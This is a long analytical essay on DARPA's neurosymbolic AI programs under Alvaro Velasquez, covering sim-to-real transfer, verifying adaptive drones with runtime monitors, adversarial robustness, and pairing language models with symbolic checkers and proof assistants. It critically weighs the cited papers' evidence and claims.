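ANSR's budget adds little evidence about the program's results. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), citing Pentagon documents, lists its funding as $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. Its analyst, Vincent Carchidi, attributes the 2026 drop to a change in budget categories and probably to the program's approaching end. The four years total $46.6 million, close to the figure in Velasquez's CV. Velasquez also writes there that his DARPA programs led to eight startups and that government agencies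 adopted some of the technology. This suggests demand for the work but is weak evidence that the technology is reliable.

### Many crude simulations instead of one good one

TIAMAT was motivated by a shortage of time. The US Air Force plans its air operations in a 24-hour window, but training a military machine in a detailed simulator can take months or years, according to DARPA's *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*. If a drone's mission moves from a city to a coast, engineers cannot build a faithful simulation of the coast by the next morning.

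In *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), Velasquez and three researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory set out the program's answer. They propose training machines in many crude simulations that share certain meanings, along with a few detailed ones. They expect such a machine to adapt to the real world faster than one trained in a single detailed simulator.

The idea makes sense because a learner picks up anything that predicts success in training. In a single simulator, that can include incidental details, such as the colour of the doors or a quirk in the physics. If the learner trains in twenty simulators where the doors all look different, it has to rely on what the doors have in common, which is that they give access to somewhere else. Noorani and colleagues call this shared meaning a semantic anchor. Traffic laws, principles of physics and Velasquez's automata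 can also be anchors. The automata qualify because "reach A, then B" means the same in every world where the agent can recognize A and B.

Some earlier work supports the hypothesis. Noorani and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Joanne Truong and others found that cruder simulation led to better transfer in robot navigation. They also cite research by Velasquez and others that used automata to transfer learning between grid worlds. However, success in grid worlds is weak evidence that transfer would work on a battlefield, and navigation is only part of what a robot has to do.

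Noorani and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap, the difference between performance in simulation and in the world, into failures of perception, planning and control. In a perception failure, a robot may misread a road sign because its colour differs from the simulated one. In a planning failure, it may be unable to find another route around an unexpected barrier. In a control failure, it may run well in simulation but lose its footing in mud.

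Anchors should help most with perception and planning, because the meanings of "sign" and "barrier" carry over from place to place. Control looks harder because, although the laws of friction are the same everywhere, a robot still has to find out how slippery a particular patch of mud is. TIAMAT therefore also has engineers use real experience to correct the simulations.

Anchors also have the labelling problem that affects Velasquez's proofs. The anchor "a door gives access" does not help a robot that mistakes a window for a door, and it is false when the door is locked.

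DARPA originally planned to cut TIAMAT from six teams to three after the first phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Solicits Proposals for Creating Improved Autonomy Transfer Techniques*. Noorani and colleagues count 14 teams. Some use mathematics close to Velasquez's. The University of Central Florida's team, for example, builds sets of possible environments and plans for the worst of them, much as in robust MDPs. Others rely more on large neural models, and DARPA encourages methods with no symbolic part. Good results in TIAMAT would therefore not automatically be evidence for neurosymbolic AI. Showing that symbols helped would require comparing the teams that used them with those that did not.

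The first stage of one of the program's two competitions takes place entirely in simulation. Teams prepare in simple simulators, including one whose world is a grid of coloured squares. At the event, they get an hour to explore indoor and outdoor environments that are new to their systems, and then each system receives a new instruction. Noorani and colleagues give the example of searching a disaster scene and reporting the location of every injured person in a blue shirt. In the second stage, real four-legged robots do a task at an undisclosed location after eight hours of practice there.

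The other competition uses driverless racing cars from the Indy Autonomous Challenge. It mainly tests planning and control, since a car at high speed has to adapt almost at once if its tyres grip less than expected.

The proposed scores for the robot competition, which are provisional, include how long a system takes to adapt, how accurately it lists objects, and how far the objects' reported positions are from their true ones. None of the scores counts collisions or broken rules, so a robot could score well while driving through places it should avoid. Noorani and colleagues wrote their paper during the first phase, so it contains plans but no results. DARPA's page on the program also describes only its aims and structure, and does not list a successor to Velasquez, who left in 2025.

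### Proofs about a machine that keeps changing

Rapid adaptation makes it harder to verify a machine before it is deployed. Suppose engineers prove that a drone's policy keeps it away from a hospital. The drone then spends eight hours adapting to a different city, which changes its policy. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to the old policy.

The engineers could try to repeat the proof on Tuesday night, and they should have enough computing time if the model is small enough. But Velasquez's 2019 method requires the transition probabilities for the new city, and TIAMAT is for environments "for which we do not have good models and simulations". The program is therefore most useful where conventional proofs are hardest to obtain.

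One solution is to let most of the system learn while a small part stays fixed. For example, a verified monitor could override the drone whenever it came too close to a forbidden zone. Because the proof covers the monitor, it can remain valid when the drone's learned policy changes. But it depends on knowing the drone's position and how quickly the drone can turn in the wind. Berkeley's TIAMAT team is working on a similar approach that combines reinforcement learning with control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a machine from moving into unsafe states.

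Monitors can also interrupt a machine so often that it fails its mission. DARPA had funded monitors in an earlier program, Assured Autonomy, and warned in the ANSR call that a brittle learner can cause this problem by repeatedly triggering the fallback. Better adaptation could reduce these interruptions, so TIAMAT's approach might make a verified monitor more practical even though it invalidates proofs about the learner.

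For armed systems, this is also a matter of policy. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. It also requires new checks after changes to a system. It does not require a mathematical proof of everything a weapon might do. An unarmed reconnaissance drone falls outside the directive, but one with ANSR's payload might not. If such a drone relearned its behaviour every day, its operators would have to repeat the checks daily or show in advance that the whole adaptation process was safe.

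### Deception, and the search for stronger assurance

Velasquez also managed Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program on defending machine learning against inputs designed to fool it. For example, a pattern printed on a vehicle might keep a camera system from detecting the vehicle. His CV lists GARD at $59 million for fiscal 2020 to 2024, so the program began well before he joined DARPA.

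Deception threatens the symbolic part of a hybrid system as well as the neural part, because the proofs depend on correct labels. "Guaranteeing" was also an ambitious word for GARD's title. DARPA wrote in the ANSR call that theorists had found that some weaknesses to deception are fundamental. In 2024, Velasquez gave a talk called "The Cat-and-Mouse Game of Adversarial Artificial Intelligence" at the hacker conference DEF CON. After GARD's last budget year, DARPA was still seeking work on the problem in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

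DARPA has had clearer success with ordinary software, whose requirements engineers can state exactly. *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) describes a program that used mathematical analysis to remove security flaws from the software of a small drone and then an autonomous Boeing helicopter. In a 2017 demonstration, hackers failed to break into the helicopter. This result is stronger evidence than a mission score because it combines proofs about the code with an attack on the real machine. Still, Albon reports that the Pentagon had made only limited use of such tools by 2025, so a successful ANSR exercise might have just as little effect on what the military buys.

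DARPA is now trying again to combine learning with proof. Grosof's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) presents a program to create new foundations for systems that learn and reason with high assurance. CLARA defines assurance more narrowly than ANSR, which accepts many kinds of evidence, including tests and risk estimates. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines it as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks. Grosof places the work in the Pentagon's basic research category, so DARPA evidently still considers the foundations unfinished more than three years after ANSR began.

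## Do large language models make symbolic methods more useful or less?

DARPA planned ANSR in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict the next word, now do much of the planning and reasoning that once seemed to need symbolic programs. Velasquez argues that the industry relies too heavily on making these models bigger, but in his experiments he uses them to produce specifications and plans that symbolic programs can work with.

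### The case against relying on scale

Neural models have been observed to improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. Velasquez and colleagues call neurosymbolic AI the antithesis of these laws in a 2025 paper, and their first objection to scaling is its cost. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million, more than universities can afford, and companies tend to keep their best models closed to outside inspection. In CU Boulder's *To 'democratize' AI, make it work more like a human brain*, Velasquez says he wants to return to a time when anyone could contribute to the state of the art. Anyone can now download capable open models, which eases the problem of access, but few organizations can afford to train one.

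The paper's standard of efficiency is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, or 3.15 megawatt-hours over 18 years. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times as much. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is loose because every person has to learn separately, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it. Spread over a million users, GPT-3's training comes to 1.3 kilowatt-hours each, though running the model takes energy too. The brain is also a network of neurons, so its efficiency shows that learning with little energy is possible, but not that explicit symbols are the way to achieve it.

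The proposed remedy concerns training, which resembles walking downhill in fog. The network adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its error. This works well on smooth ground, but the network can get stuck where the ground is sharply uneven, and developers usually respond with more data and parameters. Velasquez and colleagues propose a loop for the uneven places:

1. Lift what the network has learned into symbols, such as an automaton.
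2. Reason about the symbols and improve them.
3. Project the result back into the network's weights and resume training on smoother ground.

For the drone that collects points by repeatedly approaching the bridge, lifting might produce an automaton that cycles between "approach" and "retreat". A symbolic program could detect that the cycle never reaches "photo", and the corrected automaton would guide further training. If this worked in general, a small network might be enough.

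Researchers have built the lifting and projecting steps separately, in the kinds of systems Velasquez's tutorial covers. But the paper reports no experiment that combines them and does not explain how to translate an arbitrary set of weights into meaningful symbols. It also uses "manifold" for two different things, the shape of the data and the landscape of errors, so it is unclear which kind of unevenness the symbols should bypass. Three months earlier, in the abstract for Duke's *ECE Seminar Alvaro Velasquez* (2025), he had listed the correspondence between neural and symbolic systems as a key challenge.

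The best-known argument for scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed earlier versions that had.

Velasquez and colleagues reply with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft much worse without replays of human games to learn from. They concede that longer training might have closed the gap. The example is also weak evidence for symbols, because AlphaStar's human knowledge came from a neural network imitating those replays, much as a language model imitates text. A better example is "move 37", a famously original Go move that AlphaGo played in 2016 after learning from human games. Velasquez and colleagues mistakenly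 credit the move to the later AlphaGo Zero and suggest that human tactics might have prevented its discovery.

Their more practical replies are that developers may run out of data and that small devices cannot run huge models. The second matters especially for Velasquez's work, since a drone can carry only so much computing power. Despite its title, the paper ends by calling neurosymbolic AI "complementary" to scaling and warns against relying too much on either.

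### Small models that beat larger ones

The paper's best evidence for efficiency comes from off-road driving. *PhysORD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) predicted where an all-terrain vehicle would be over the next two seconds from its starting state and the driver's commands. Two small neural networks estimate the forces on the vehicle and how its potential energy changes. An equation from classical mechanics then turns these estimates into the next position, so the networks don't have to learn the laws of motion.

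PhysORD has 5,800 parameters, 96.9 percent fewer than the purely neural system it was compared with, and its overall error was 46.7 percent lower. It matched the neural system's best result in 0.17 percent of the training time. In a separate test with 1 percent of the data, its error was 1.43, slightly higher than the neural system's 1.37 with all the data.

Velasquez and colleagues merge the two tests into one claim of matching the state of the art with a fraction of both the time and the data. Elsewhere they cite PhysORD as an example of networks that outperform models "one hundred times their size" with 1 percent of the data. The larger model was about 33 times the size of PhysORD, which did not outperform it with so little data. The result is still impressive for a vehicle. But GPT-3 is almost a million times larger than even the larger network, and nobody has an equation for language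 or crowds as reliable as the laws of motion.

Their main example from language is Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) presented in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. It makes a language model's text satisfy a rule that the user writes as an automaton. For each possible next word, a second, simpler statistical model estimates how likely the finished text is to satisfy the rule. Ctrl-G multiplies this estimate by the language model's probability for the word.

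Suppose a sentence must contain "gets cold", and the language model gives "and" a 60 percent chance of coming next and "gets" a 5 percent chance. If the sentence would go on to contain the phrase 10 percent of the time after "and" and 90 percent of the time after "gets", multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives "and" a score of 6 percent and "gets" 4.5 percent. "Gets" is now three-quarters as likely as "and". Once too few words remain to fit the phrase in after "and", the score for "and" drops to zero, so the finished sentence is certain to contain the phrase.

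Using a 7-billion-parameter language model, Ctrl-G satisfied human judges over 30 percent more often than GPT-4, a 2023 model, when inserting text into stories under such rules. But the guarantee covers only the wording, so Ctrl-G could force a drone's flight plan to include "avoid the hospital" without making the route avoid it. Velasquez and colleagues also acknowledge that Ctrl-G does not remove the cost they object to, because it starts from an already trained language model.

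### A language model as a fallible teacher

Velasquez has also used language models to help write the automaton that defines a task, which people usually do by hand. The method builds on a scheme Dana Angluin published in 1987, in which a learner reconstructs an unknown automaton by querying whether particular sequences of events are acceptable. The learner then submits a complete candidate to a checker, which either approves it or returns a sequence that the candidate gets wrong.

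In *L∗LM* (2024), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues had a language model answer the questions about sequences and let it say that it was unsure. But a model can also be confidently wrong, and asking again may not help. If it answers a question correctly only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote over 101 attempts will be right only about 2 percent of the time. In *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (2024), Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez therefore let the checker's counterexamples override the language model.

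Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, improved the method and proved a guarantee for it. Their worked example is abstract, but it fits a hangar door with a single button that opens the door when it is closed and closes it when it is open. The door starts closed and must end closed, so an acceptable sequence has an even number of presses. The learner proceeds as follows:

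1. It asks about short sequences. The language model rightly accepts zero presses but wrongly accepts one.
2. It works out which histories lead to the same state by adding the same continuations to each and comparing the answers. If the model errs independently on 10 percent of questions, answers for two histories in the same state will differ about 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). For "no presses" and "one press" the correct answers always differ, so the model's answers will differ about 82 percent of the time. The learner concludes that these are separate states.
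3. It builds an automaton with one state for "closed" and one for "open". The transitions are right, but because of the error in step 1 the automaton accepts both states.
4. The checker returns "one press" as a counterexample. The learner corrects the label and submits the automaton again, and the checker approves it.

The results depend heavily on how the language model answers:

| How the language model answers | Wrong answers | Automata learned exactly |
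|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 15.6% | 25% |
| Reasons step by step | 6.8% | 57% |
| Reasons, then checks the reasoning | 4.4% | 68% |
| Reasons with help from similar examples | 4.7% | 82% |
| Writes a short program that answers every question | 1.3% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues describe a test set of 200 automata with 2 to 50 states, but their success rates seem to come from the 28 textbook exercises used in the 2024 paper. Every rate is a multiple of one twenty-eighth, and the scores for the conventional algorithms are identical to those in the 2024 paper.

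The proof shows that if the language model is wrong less than half the time and the checker is perfect, the learner will very probably find exactly the right automaton. A perfect checker is difficult to provide because it must already be able to tell when a candidate is wrong. That is easy for a hangar door, but the paper's motivating example is a car in a city with unfamiliar driving customs, where a simulator acts as the checker. Someone would first have to build those customs into the simulator, and might then be able to write the automaton directly. When Chen and colleagues used a checker that missed up to 10 percent of errors, the learner still typically succeeded 80 to 95 percent of the time, but without the guarantee.

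The learned automaton could serve as a reward machine or as a monitor that blocks unsafe actions. It could also be useful in Velasquez's current DARPA-funded project, which treats AI alignment as a sequential decision-making problem.

### From a request to a plan

Language models can also translate a person's request into a form that a symbolic planner can use. *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for planning airlifts, developed partly at Velasquez's company. A user might type "get the medical supplies out before the storm". A language model turns the request into a formal goal, a conventional planner searches for a plan, and a symbolic program checks the plan against rules about safety and resources. If the language model misunderstands the request, the planner may find an excellent plan for a goal the user didn't intend.

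The researchers therefore concentrate on a narrow part of the translation, which is deciding whether the user wants to look something up, update the database or make a plan. They used 400 labelled examples to train a network that places similar requests close together, so that each category forms a cluster. They used another 200 to estimate how reliable the classification is at different distances from a cluster's centre. Suppose 60 of the 200 are at least as close to the "plan" centre as a new request, and 3 of those 60 belong to other categories. The estimated chance that the new request is about planning is 1 − 3/60, or 95 percent. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the assistant asks the user a question before going on.

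Yang and colleagues call this figure a guaranteed lower bound, but it is an average over every example within that distance. If the 3 mistakes are all among the 10 examples farthest from the centre, a request that far out has only about a 70 percent chance of being classified correctly. The estimate also assumes that new requests resemble the 200 examples, and requests made in an emergency may not.

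A small model further trained with these estimates scored 96 percent on 200 test requests, compared with 73 percent for the same model without that training. The trained model also beat much larger models, including GPT-5. However, the paper's accuracy figure counts only requests that pass the threshold, while the larger models had to classify every request, so part of the lead may come from setting difficult cases aside. A version that used the model's ordinary confidence score reached 92 percent, so the special estimate accounts for only a small part of the gain.

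Even a valid guarantee would cover only the choice among three categories. The assistant could correctly classify a request as one for a plan and still send the supplies to the wrong airfield. If its database lists a flooded runway as open, the symbolic checker will approve a plan that uses it. Yang and colleagues leave certification of the whole process to future work.

*SayNav* (Rajvanshi, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), which Velasquez co-wrote with researchers at SRI, uses a language model to plan a robot's search for three objects in an unfamiliar simulated house. As the robot explores, it builds a graph of rooms, furniture and objects. The language model uses this graph to suggest where to look next, such as on a desk for a laptop. The robot found all three objects in 64 percent of trials, against 56 percent for a baseline that started with accurate information about the house. SayNav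 shows how a symbolic map can keep a language model's suggestions relevant to the house's actual layout, but it offers no guarantee. The simulator also labelled the objects in the robot's images, so the trials avoided the recognition problem that a real robot would face.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Velasquez and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scaling by itself "may not suffice" for rigorous reasoning, citing experiments in which models scored almost perfectly on one set of logic problems but failed on problems of the same type drawn from a different distribution. Later evidence weighs against this cautious claim. During 2026, general-purpose models proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove. Those proofs could not have been in the training data, so the models had to construct new and rigorous arguments.

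Many of the proofs also have versions in Lean, a programming language in which a small symbolic program checks every step. The program can check proofs that are too long for a person to realistically check by reading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes one that is 13 million lines long. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, but nobody had written a complete proof that a computer could check until Anthropic's model Claude did so in 11 days, largely on its own.

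The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained why language models and proof checkers work so well together. A model can produce any amount of nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Velasquez's automaton learner also checks suggestions from a fallible source, but its check is less reliable than a proof checker.

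These results support Velasquez's case for assurance much more than his case for efficiency. A symbolic checker turned unreliable output into results people can trust. But the models were large, expensive and built by the companies whose dominance he criticizes. They also used Lean as an external tool, so nobody had to translate their weights into symbols.

The same approach now works for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that developers normally use to test the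 libraries with random inputs. They show that the programs will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, given a model of the processor and operating system.

Proofs that are easier to produce could help make autonomous machines safer, for example by verifying the code of a drone's monitor. But a model of a processor can be almost perfect because engineers design processors to follow exact rules, while wind, cameras and people can't be modeled as exactly. A proof that image software never crashes also doesn't establish that it can recognize a hospital. Not crashing is a requirement for almost any program, but much of a drone's task has no exact specification.

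Some of Velasquez's allies still doubt that scale is enough. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) point to large models' persistent problems with reliable reasoning and call neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to robust reasoning. Their paper appeared in March, before Claude's proofs about Fermat's theorem and the software libraries. They also describe the field as a "broad church". If the field includes a general language model that uses Lean, those proofs count in its favour, but they do not show that anyone needs a special hybrid architecture.

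Some researchers would drop the specially trained neural parts and connect general models to symbolic programs through prompts. They argue that training a network together with a symbolic program has rarely worked beyond simple problems because it takes so much computing, data and programming. SayNav fits this view, since its planner was an existing language model with a few examples in its prompt. The logistics assistant fits it less well, because further training made a small model more accurate than much larger ones. PhysORD is the clearest exception, because it predicts a vehicle's motion in steps of a tenth of a second, while the logistics model takes 1.33 seconds to classify one request.
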